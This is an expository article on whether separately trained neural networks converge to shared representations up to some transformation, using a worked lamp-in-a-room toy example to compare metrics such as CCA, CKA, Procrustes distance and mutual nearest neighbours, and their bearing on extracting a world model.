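# Convergence of learned representations up to transformation, and what it means for extracting a single world model

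## What would it mean for two networks to share one world model?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers at each layer. Networks trained separately, from different random starting points and sometimes on different kinds of data, often produce lists with much the same structure. Huh and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge toward one shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrows the claim to agreement about which inputs lie close together. Even if some version of the hypothesis holds, reading the world model out of one good network may not be the same as reading it out of all of them.

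In this literature, calling two networks' representations "the same" always means that their numbers match after some transformation, such as a rotation, a reordering of the neurons, or a more drastic change. What the claim implies depends heavily on which transformations are allowed.

### Representations and the maps between them

A network's *representation* of n inputs at a layer of d neurons is the n-by-d matrix of that layer's activations, with one row per input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses this definition. Each row is the layer's encoding of one input, and each column is one neuron's response across all the inputs. Both networks in a comparison receive the same inputs in the same order (or matched pairs, such as an image for one and its caption for the other), so the rows of their matrices correspond. The columns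 have no such correspondence, because neuron 7 in one network has no prior connection to neuron 7 in the other.

A comparison therefore needs a rule about which differences to ignore. This rule is a *transformation class*, a set of reversible maps that includes the reverse of each map and any map made by chaining others in the set. Two representations are equivalent under the class if some map in it turns one into the other. No class suits every purpose. For example, Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) in which an axis runs from "dark" to "bright". A rotation would change what such axes mean, so a rotated copy should not count as equivalent in that case.

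The choices are easier to see in a toy example. Three networks receive the same four photographs of a room. A lamp stands east of the centre in one photograph, and north, west and south of it in the others. Each network has a layer of two neurons, so the layer represents each photograph as a point in the plane.

| Lamp | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1, 0) |
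| North | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| West | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, −1.41) | (−1, 0) |
| South | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |

Network B's representation is network A's rotated by 45 degrees, and network C's is network A's with the first coordinate halved. When plotted, A is a long diamond, B is the same diamond tilted, and C is a square. Whether the three count as the same depends on which class of transformations is allowed. The usual classes are nested, from the strictest to the loosest.

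| Class | What it allows | What it preserves | Size of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering the neurons | Each neuron's responses, under a new label | d! maps |
| Signed permutation | Reordering and sign flips | Each axis, up to its direction | 2ᵈ · d! maps |
| Orthogonal | Any rotation or reflection | Distances and angles between inputs | d(d − 1)/2 free parameters |
| Invertible linear | Stretching and shearing as well | What a linear readout can recover | d² free parameters |
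| Arbitrary invertible | Any reversible map | The bare information about the input | No finite number |

Compared neuron by neuron, A and B look unrelated. A's first neuron tracks east and west and stays at zero for north and south, while both of B's neurons respond to every photograph. No reordering or sign flip of the neurons turns A into B. But all the distances between photographs match. East and west are 4 apart in both networks, north and south are 2 apart, and the diamond's corner at the east point measures about 53 degrees. A and B are therefore equivalent under the orthogonal class, but not under any stricter class.

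Network C fails the orthogonal test, since its east and west points are only 2 apart and its corners are right angles. But it preserves *linear decodability*, meaning that if some weighted sum of A's neurons gives a quantity, some weighted sum of C's neurons gives it too. For example, weights of (0.5, 0) on A's neurons, (0.35, 0.35) on B's and (1, 0) on C's all recover how far east the lamp stands (1, 0, −1 and 0 for the four photographs). Researchers focus on linear readouts on the premise that the next layer can easily use whatever a weighted sum can recover. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) traces this premise through much of neuroscience and machine learning. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) also explains that multiplying a layer's activations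 by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse leaves the output unchanged.

However, a linear readout needs weights twice as large for C as for A, and many readouts penalize large weights. Harvey and colleagues point out that rotations and shifts leave the accuracy of such a readout unchanged. Stretching the representation generally changes it, so what a linear readout can recover depends slightly on its weight penalty.

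A and C also both have a first neuron that tracks east and west, which B lacks. Rescaling individual axes keeps each neuron's role but changes the distances, so it doesn't fit into the nested classes. As Kornblith and colleagues observe, a comparison unaffected by both rotations and axis-by-axis rescaling is unaffected by every invertible linear map, because any such map can be broken down into a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation (with reflections allowed). For a layer of 1,000 neurons, rotations have 499,500 free parameters, while invertible linear maps have a million.

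The loosest class allows any reversible map and preserves much less. Such a map of the plane could swap A's east and north points and leave the other two in place. Every photograph would still have its own point, so no information would be lost, but no weighted sum, even with a constant added, would recover how far east the lamp stands. Mutual information, which measures how much two variables reveal about each other, does not change under any reversible map, and Kornblith and colleagues judge it not useful for comparing representations.

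So saying that two networks agree or disagree means little without naming the test. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order tests of agreement by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. A and C can therefore pass a linear test and fail a distance test without contradiction. Shi and colleagues argue that recent studies of the same pretrained models reached conflicting conclusions because they relied on tests of different strengths, and that the Platonic claim is near the top of the order while the evidence for it is near the bottom.

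### From a representation to a world model

Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu's own broad definition includes any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) defines the term more narrowly. The internal state must summarise more than the current observation, it must evolve in a way that predicts what comes next, and if an agent acts, it must reflect the consequences of those actions. An image classifier's features don't meet this definition, however rich they are. For extraction, the relevant definition is similar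 to this narrower one, in that a world model is internal structure that encodes the state of the environment and how it changes, in a form that could be used for prediction or planning.

The "how it changes" part has all the ambiguity of the state. Suppose the lamp moves a quarter of the way round the room at each step, from east to north to west to south. In network C's coordinates the rule is a quarter turn, (x, y) → (−y, x). In network A's it is (x, y) → (−2y, x/2). Both rules predict perfectly, and they are the same rule in different coordinates, because converting A's point to C's coordinates, applying the quarter turn and converting back gives A's formula. Two networks could therefore share the lamp's dynamics completely and still seem mismatched to someone comparing their formulas. It is less clear how far real networks share dynamics, because most of the evidence concerns static inputs.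 *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in action-conditioned transitions as largely unexplored.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) addresses the narrower question of when a network contains a model of the current state, leaving aside the effects of actions. Its definition uses two maps. A modelling function maps the full world to a simplified description, for example from the real room to the lamp's bearing. A *readout* maps the network's activations to the same description. The network contains the model if applying the modelling function to the world gives the same result as going through the camera, the network and the readout. Both maps must come from classes of simple functions, since almost anything would qualify with an unrestricted readout.

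In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and when the researchers fixed its value by hand, the mood of the generated text changed accordingly. If they had inserted a 45-degree rotation after that layer and undone it in the weights that follow, the network would have generated exactly the same text. Sentiment might no longer be readable from any single neuron, but it would still be readable from a weighted sum of neurons. An investigator who reads only single neurons could therefore conclude that the world model had vanished, while one who allows weighted sums would find it intact. Choosing which readouts to allow thus means taking a view on which transformations matter.

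### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

The question of how much of a representation training determines is one of *identifiability*. In classical statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of data. The weights of a neural network are not identifiable in this sense, because reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Theorists therefore ask only whether the data and the training objective determine the representation up to a class of transformations.

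*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that the word "identifiability" covers. Each setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible expected loss produces a function f from inputs to activations.

- *Statistical identifiability* up to a class H: for any two optimal settings, with functions f and f′, some map h in H gives f = h ∘ f′. Every optimal run yields the same representation, up to H.
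- *Structural identifiability* up to H: the data come from *latent variables* u, unobserved quantities such as the lamp's position, and for every optimal setting some h in H gives h ∘ f = u. Every optimal run recovers the world's actual variables, up to H.

Nelson and colleagues also allow a small error in both. Their definitions are idealised in another way, because they concern the exact minimisers of the expected loss, whereas real training uses finite data and imperfect optimisation.

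With exact equality, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because we can map any run to u and then map u to any other run. Statistical identifiability does not imply structural identifiability. Suppose the lamp always stands one metre from the centre, so that network C has the true positions. Suppose also that training always produces the long diamond and leaves only its orientation to chance, giving A on one run and B on the next. Any two runs then match perfectly after a rotation, but every run puts east and west twice as far apart as north and south, which no rotation can correct. The representation is therefore statistically identifiable up to rotation but not structurally identifiable up to rotation. If we allow all invertible linear maps, it becomes structurally identifiable as well, because we can now halve an axis, but we can no longer draw any conclusions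 about distances.

Shared distortions like this are common in statistics. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. If y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares with enough data returns the line y = x − 1/6 every time. The result is reproducible even though the true relationship is not a line. They suggest that the same could happen with masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. These networks can't reconstruct images perfectly, so separate runs might agree on an approximation to the process behind the images. More runs of the same kind would not expose the error. Varying the architecture and the objective should help somewhat, but networks trained on photographs would still share biases that come from how cameras work and what photographers choose to shoot.

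Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind, using Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. An internal state that occurs in response to dogs may also occur in response to a horse in poor light, and correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks that mistake the same horses for dogs will align closely. Their alignment shows that they organise inputs in similar ways, but it does not establish what either network represents.

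### What an extracted world model would be

The question matters in practice because extraction looks feasible in at least some settings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives an algorithm that takes a sufficiently general agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and approximates how the environment changes from state to state. The error shrinks as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. The proposed uses include building safer agents. But if networks converge only up to a transformation, it is unclear what someone has found when they extract "the" world model.

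In the example of the lamp in the room, the statement "the first neuron tracks east and west" is true of networks A and C but false of B. The statement "east and west are twice as far apart as north and south" is true of A and B, and therefore of every run in the imagined training process, but it is false of the room. The statement "some weighted sum of the activations gives the lamp's eastward position" is true of all three networks, but the weights differ between them, and the four points alone don't show which sum gives the eastward position.

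Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that identifiability results recover an equivalence class, never a unique latent state of the world, and that the structure shared by all members of the class is the real finding. They compare this to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. The shared structure is enough for some purposes. For example, any of the three systems gives the lamp's next position correctly, provided the readout changes along with the coordinates. But an investigator who wants to find the direction that means "east" in an unfamiliar network needs either a much smaller class or some fact from outside the network, such as one photograph in which the lamp's position is already known.

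## Which differences does each similarity metric ignore?

A similarity metric takes two representations of the same inputs and returns a single number. It is *invariant* to a transformation if applying that transformation to either representation never changes the number. Each metric's formula determines which class of transformations it ignores, whether or not the person using it chose that class deliberately. Most evidence for convergence consists of these scores, and two researchers using different metrics to compare networks A and B from the lamp example can correctly report 0.71 and 1.

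Let X and Y be the two matrices, with one row per input. Most of the metrics first centre the columns by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs, so they ignore any constant shift. The lamp networks are already centred. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

### Canonical correlation

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) takes a weighted sum of neurons from each network, Xw and Yv, and chooses the weights w and v that make the two sums as correlated as possible. It then repeats this, keeping each new pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has p correlations, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The usual score is their average, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, or the average of their squares.

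Multiplying X on the right by any invertible matrix M leaves the set of possible weighted sums unchanged, because weights of M⁻¹w on the new neurons give XM·M⁻¹w = Xw, which is what w gave on the old ones. The best correlations therefore stay the same, and CCA gives A and C a score of 1, just as it does A and B.

CCA gives every direction in a layer equal weight, including low-variance directions, which are often mostly noise. *Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) first reduces each representation to its main principal components, keeping enough of these uncorrelated directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on them. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map doesn't change the retained subspace. A's two components explain 80% and 20% of its variance, so SVCCA keeps both and A's score with C is still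 1. But stretching A's first coordinate tenfold would raise the east–west share to 99.75%, and SVCCA would then discard the north–south direction. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each network instead of a fixed share of the variance.

Another variant, *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA), keeps every correlation but weights each by how much of the first layer's activity it accounts for. It computes the weights neuron by neuron from absolute values, so even a rotation can change the score.

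### Inner products and distances between inputs

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) does not match neurons at all. The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activations. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

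The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If a rotation or reflection Q turns X into XQ, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. CKA depends on X only through XXᵀ, so rotations and reflections don't change it. Multiplying all of X by a constant doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels in the ratio. A general invertible map M gives XMMᵀXᵀ instead, and MMᵀ is usually not the identity, so M can change CKA.

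For the lamp networks, AAᵀ has entries of 4 and −4 in the rows and columns for the east and west photographs, entries of 1 and −1 in those for north and south, and zeros elsewhere. CCᵀ has zeros in the same places, and its other entries are 1 and −1 with the same signs as in AAᵀ. The products of matching entries add up to 20, and the norms of the two matrices are √68 and √8, so the CKA of A and C is 20/√544 ≈ 0.857. The CKA of A and B is exactly 1.

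Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA and CCA as sums over pairs of principal components, one from each network. CCA adds up the squared overlaps between the components, while CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components, so the components with the most variance dominate the score. Mild stretching barely changes CKA. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned information from networks, proves that an uneven stretch of size ε changes CKA by at most order ε. Shrinking A's first coordinate by 10% leaves its CKA with the original at 0.9985.

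*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares relations between inputs. For each network, one similarity function fills in a table of all pairs of inputs, and a second function compares the two tables. Klabunde and colleagues stress that the choice of the first function determines the invariances. With Euclidean distances in the table, RSA is invariant to rotation. The original version used Pearson correlation across neurons, which is not invariant to rotation because it subtracts each input's average activation, and a rotation can change that average. In network B, the east photograph activates both neurons equally, so the subtraction leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined.

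When the tables hold Euclidean distances and are compared by rank correlation, A and B score 1 but A and C score 0. In A, east–west is the longest distance and north–south the shortest, while in C these two tie for longest, so their contributions to the correlation cancel exactly. Six distances are far too few for a serious analysis by rank correlation. CKA gives A and C a score of 0.857.

### The best alignment

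The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* rotates one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖X − YQ‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*)

Here ‖XᵀY‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes). Dividing the nuclear norm by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖ gives a similarity between 0 and 1 that also ignores overall size. For example, AᵀC has singular values 4 and 2, and the norms of A and C are √10 and 2, so their similarity is 6/(2√10) ≈ 0.949.

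Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the centred matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, a quantity from quantum information theory that involves no alignment. Aligning neurons and comparing relations between inputs can therefore be the same calculation. They also note that the Procrustes distance is zero exactly when all the pairwise Euclidean distances match, so Procrustes similarity and CKA give a perfect score to the same pairs of representations. Below a perfect score, the two measures are only loosely related, and the researchers do not expect them to be interchangeable in practice.

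*Permutation matching* minimises the same leftover but can only reorder the neurons. The highest similarity it can reach for A and B is 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees. For A and C it gives 0.949 again, because rotation did not improve the match. A variant that pairs neurons by correlation instead of distance would give A and C a score of 1, since rescaling a neuron does not change its correlations.

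### Nearest neighbours

*Mutual k-nearest neighbours* (mKNN) ignores everything about a representation except which inputs lie closest to which. For each input, it finds the k nearest others in each network, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k, then averages over the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar measure, k-NN Jaccard similarity, which divides the same count by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. An input that scores m under mKNN scores m/(2 − m) under Jaccard similarity, so both measures rank inputs in the same order.

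By Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbour of the north photograph at (0, 1) in network A is the south one, 2 units away. In network C it is east or west, about 1.41 units away. With k = 2, east and west each have the same two neighbours in both networks, while north and south each have only one in common, so mKNN is 0.75. Much of the literature instead measures closeness by the angle between activation vectors. With that measure, mKNN between A and C is 1, because all four points lie on the axes and halving an axis doesn't change the angles between them.

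| Metric | Ignores, besides shifts | A and B (turned) | A and C (one axis halved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | Rotation, overall size; other linear maps only if the same subspace survives | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall size | 1 | 0.857 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | Rotation, overall size, anything else that keeps the order of distances | 1 | 0 |
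| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, overall size | 1 | 0.949 |
| Permutation matching, normalised | Reordering, overall size | 0.707 | 0.949 |
| mKNN, k = 2, Euclidean | Rotation, overall size, anything else that keeps the neighbours | 1 (ties broken alike) | 0.75 |

Only permutation matching is affected by the 45-degree rotation. In the last column, four metrics that all ignore rotation and overall size give scores from 0 to 0.949 for the same pair. Knowing which differences a metric ignores is therefore not enough to predict how much the others will affect its score.

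Every metric in the table ignores differences in the noise around a network's average responses. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, built 99 toy networks whose responses to an input vary at random each time it is presented. The networks' average responses were identical up to rotation, but the size and correlation of the noise differed. CKA, RSA and CCA all missed these differences because they compared only the averages, even though noise affects how well a network can tell two inputs apart.

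### Choosing the class first

It would be cleaner to decide which differences to ignore and then derive the metric. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a recipe for doing so. Choose a set G of transformations and a preprocessing step φ, and define

d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)T‖

They prove that the result is a true distance under two conditions. First, G must be a transformation class (mathematically, a group). Second, every map in G must be an isometry, meaning that applying it to two representations does not change how far apart they are. The distance is then zero exactly when some map in G turns one preprocessed representation into the other. It is also the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

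The recipe gives permutation matching when G is the set of permutations, and the Procrustes distance when G is the set of rotations and reflections. Invertible linear maps fail the second condition because they can stretch a representation. Minimising over all linear maps amounts to linear regression, which can predict X from Y better than Y from X. Williams and colleagues avoid this by first *whitening* each representation, which makes its variance equal in every direction, and then allowing only rotations. Whitening turns A's long diamond into a square like C's, so the distance between A and C becomes zero. A parameter α sets the amount of whitening, from none at α = 1 to full whitening at α = 0. At α = 0.5, the similarity of A and C is 0.975, between the Procrustes score of 0.949 and the CCA score of 1.

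Clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two networks be no greater than the sum of their distances to a third. One minus the cosine can violate it. Suppose network 2 is at an angle of 30 degrees to both network 1 and network 3, which are at 60 degrees to each other. Networks 1 and 3 then have a dissimilarity of 0.5, but each has a dissimilarity of only 0.13 to network 2. The angle itself, the arccosine of the similarity, satisfies the inequality. Williams and colleagues looked for violations with a regularised version of average canonical correlation and found them for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image classifiers compared at their first layer.

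The recipe also works with classes of transformations that the standard metrics lack. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each image, and it makes sense to ignore a shift of the whole grid. A rotation-invariant metric applied to the flattened grid ignores much more, including any scrambling of positions that is the same for every image. Williams and colleagues' convolutional metric ignores only shifts across the grid and rotations among the channels (the features computed at each position). Classes that allow more transformations also need more inputs before the estimated distance stabilizes.

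### Which differences should a metric ignore?

The recipe doesn't specify G, and researchers disagree about which G to use. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity metric should ignore rotations and overall size, but not other linear maps.

Their best-known objection to linear invariance is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any metric invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation (one in which no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'). With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 neurons, the activations form an invertible square matrix X, and the map X⁻¹Y turns it into any other such matrix Y. The metric therefore couldn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. More inputs would solve the problem in principle, but some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training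 set has images.

A second objection would apply even with unlimited data. Kornblith and colleagues observe that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, and hence similar distances between inputs. Other methods use the information in these distances, for example to transfer the style of one picture to another. A metric invariant to linear maps ignores these distances, and gives the same score to two networks that agree only on their large components as to two that agree only on their small ones.

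They also argue from how training works. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes how training proceeds. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, rotating the activations leaves the possible courses of training and their probabilities unchanged.

Raghu and colleagues argued for linear invariance in 2017, when they introduced SVCCA, on the grounds that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. If A and C feed into networks that compute the same function, it seems odd to say that they represent the room differently. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) relays the counterexample of batch normalisation, which applies an invertible linear map to a layer's activations and changes the network's behaviour.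 The example doesn't settle much, because Raghu's argument assumes that the next layer compensates for the map, and here the behaviour changes because it does not.

The two camps seem to follow different principles. One is to ignore whatever doesn't affect training, and the other is to ignore whatever doesn't affect the output. Klabunde and colleagues state the general rule that a metric should be invariant to exactly the transformations under which the representations count as equivalent. The second principle fits the question of identifiability, which is what the data and the objective determine, because the equivalent representations are then those that produce the same outputs.

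Applied strictly, this rule gives different answers for different layers. A linear output layer can compensate for any invertible linear map of the representation just before it, which favours CCA or a whitened shape metric. For some families of models, theorems on linear identifiability determine the representation only up to such a map. Many hidden layers instead apply a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. The neighbouring weights can then, in general, absorb only a reordering of the neurons and a rescaling of each by a positive factor. Halving one neuron's activations, which is how C differs from A, would therefore not count as a difference, but B's rotation would. CKA instead ignores the rotation and counts the halving. Klabunde and colleagues list versions of CKA and Procrustes built for the transformations that ReLU layers allow, but researchers seldom use them.

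The output principle looks like the better default for studying convergence. With a metric that ignores fewer transformations, a low score may reflect only differences that the training objective left unconstrained. But a high CKA score is then more interesting, because the networks share distances between representations that their outputs did not require. Something else, perhaps training dynamics, must have produced that similarity.

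### Do the scores track anything that matters?

Alternatively, we can test metrics on pairs of networks for which we know something about the right answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, at most 15.1% with SVCCA, and 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, depending on how the correlations were averaged. The gap was smaller on Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, and every metric did reasonably well there.

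This test treats differences between random initializations as noise. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) also tested whether a metric detects changes that do matter. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a linear classifier could still predict a sentence's sentiment from what was left. They counted a deletion as detected once the metric showed a bigger difference than it did between two random initializations.

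PWCCA detected the change only after about 55% of the components had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA at 97%, when accuracy was 63% and guessing would have given 50%. Because of the weighting by variance, the small components contributed almost nothing to the score, even though they carried usable information. PWCCA had the opposite fault of being too sensitive. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of a single model.

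Ding and colleagues then measured how closely each metric's distances tracked differences in behaviour across many models. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly.

| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, layer depth | Linear classifier, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
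| Random start, layer depth | Linear classifier, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start, deleted components | Linear classifier, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences built to defeat shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

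Procrustes is always the best metric or close to it, although no metric does well in the last two rows. The fourth row undermines the layer-matching test, because models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60% on the shortcut sentences. Some of the variation between seeds is therefore real, and a metric that ignores it misses real differences between models.

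Can the score change while the behaviour stays the same? Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that it can. They take a representation and move some of its points a distance c in any one direction, leaving the other points, a set S, where they are. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

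where ρ is the fraction of points in S (at most a half), x runs over all the points, and D measures how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. The result also covers a single outlier, since moving one point is equivalent, up to a shift, to moving all the others. In network A, ρ is then 1/4 and D is 100/68. Dragging the north photograph far away takes CKA down to 0.16, even though the other three points have not moved. In a set of 10,000 inputs, the first factor would be about 0.0001.

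The same displacement also lowers Procrustes similarity, to about 0.37. Neighbour-based scores should hold up better in a large sample, since one distant point can only affect its own neighbour list and the lists it used to be on. Kornblith and colleagues also tried CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which can be tuned to emphasise short distances. Davari and colleagues found that, with the most local setting they tried, the score did not change when they moved one of two clusters away from the other, but that setting scored only 80.6% in the layer-matching test. Even so, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reached the same main conclusion with this local version as with linear CKA, that the training objective matters more than architecture or size for whether similarities between models carry over from one dataset to another.

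Davari and colleagues then took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and computed the CKA between every pair of its layers, which gives a grid of scores. They retrained the network to keep its outputs while making the grid resemble a chosen picture, such as a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The pictures were recognisable in the resulting grids, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network towards such grids, and the researchers say that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. But the experiment shows that we can't infer what a network does from its CKA scores alone. They advise particular caution with downloaded models, whose training history is often unknown.

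*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, testing 24 metrics on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks that differ only in their random seed. Three check whether the metric can tell apart groups of networks that should differ because their training involved random labels, misleading shortcuts or different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

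No metric ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs, while Jaccard similarity, a relative of mKNN, ranked first on vision. Results also depended on the test. In one vision model, CKA perfectly separated the networks trained on different shortcuts (1.00), but in BERT it scored only 0.38, against 0.64 for the neighbour-based metrics. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they normalise overall size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at identifying which BERT models had learned from random labels. Those models evidently differ in the scale of their activations, which most of the standard metrics discard.

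*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a more direct test, which joins the front of one network to the back of another and checks whether the hybrid works. A harder version of the test uses images altered so that the front network represents them just as it represents the originals. On these images, CKA could differ considerably from the functional similarity measured with the hybrids. Unlike a hybrid's performance, CKA values are also hard to interpret. For example, the baseline for a score of 0.8 is uncertain, because wide layers and few inputs can raise CKA between unrelated networks.

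## What still converges once similarity scores are corrected?

Most of the evidence for convergence is that similarity scores rise as networks become larger or more capable. But larger networks also have wider layers and more of them, either of which can raise the scores even when the networks share nothing. Several groups corrected for this in 2026. Their results narrow the original claim, though the groups disagree about how much of it still holds.

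### The Platonic hypothesis and its endpoint

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives three reasons why networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data should converge toward one model of reality. Each additional task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

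*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the claim as convergence to one representation "up to some transform", and notes that there are various ways to make this precise. The endpoint that Huh and colleagues propose implies one answer. They imagine a world of discrete events that every camera or writer records without loss, so that each event has exactly one image and one sentence. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs, then does best with a representation f that satisfies

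⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c

Here P(a | b) is the probability of seeing a close in time to b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a and b, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Lossless recording preserves these probabilities, so an image network and a text network should learn the same table of inner products.

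In the lamp example, suppose that two photographs taken close together show the lamp in the same position with probability 4/9, in each of the two adjacent positions with probability 2/9, and in the opposite position with probability 1/9. Each position has an overall probability of 1/4, so the PMI values are log(16/9), log(8/9) and log(4/9), or about 0.58, −0.12 and −0.81. Adding a constant of 0.12 gives 0.69, 0 and −0.69, which are network C's inner products multiplied by 0.69. The learner therefore arrives at C's square, slightly shrunk. Every rotation of the square has the same inner products, so the objective doesn't favour one over another. Even if the hypothesis is exactly right, the representation it predicts is determined only up to an orthogonal transformation, once centring has removed the constant.

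The endpoint also omits part of a world model, because co-occurrence is symmetric in time. A lamp that tends to circle clockwise and one that tends to circle anticlockwise produce the same table. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that image and text representations align, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The PMI table partly answers this objection, because two representations can share a table of inner products. But the table covers only pairs of events, and Huh and colleagues present it as just one candidate for the endpoint.

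Their main evidence uses mKNN with k = 10. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks agreed more closely with one another. To compare modalities, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbour lists overlapped with those of the vision models. They also found that colour co-occurrence in images and language models' representations of colour words both roughly reproduce the layout of human colour perception.

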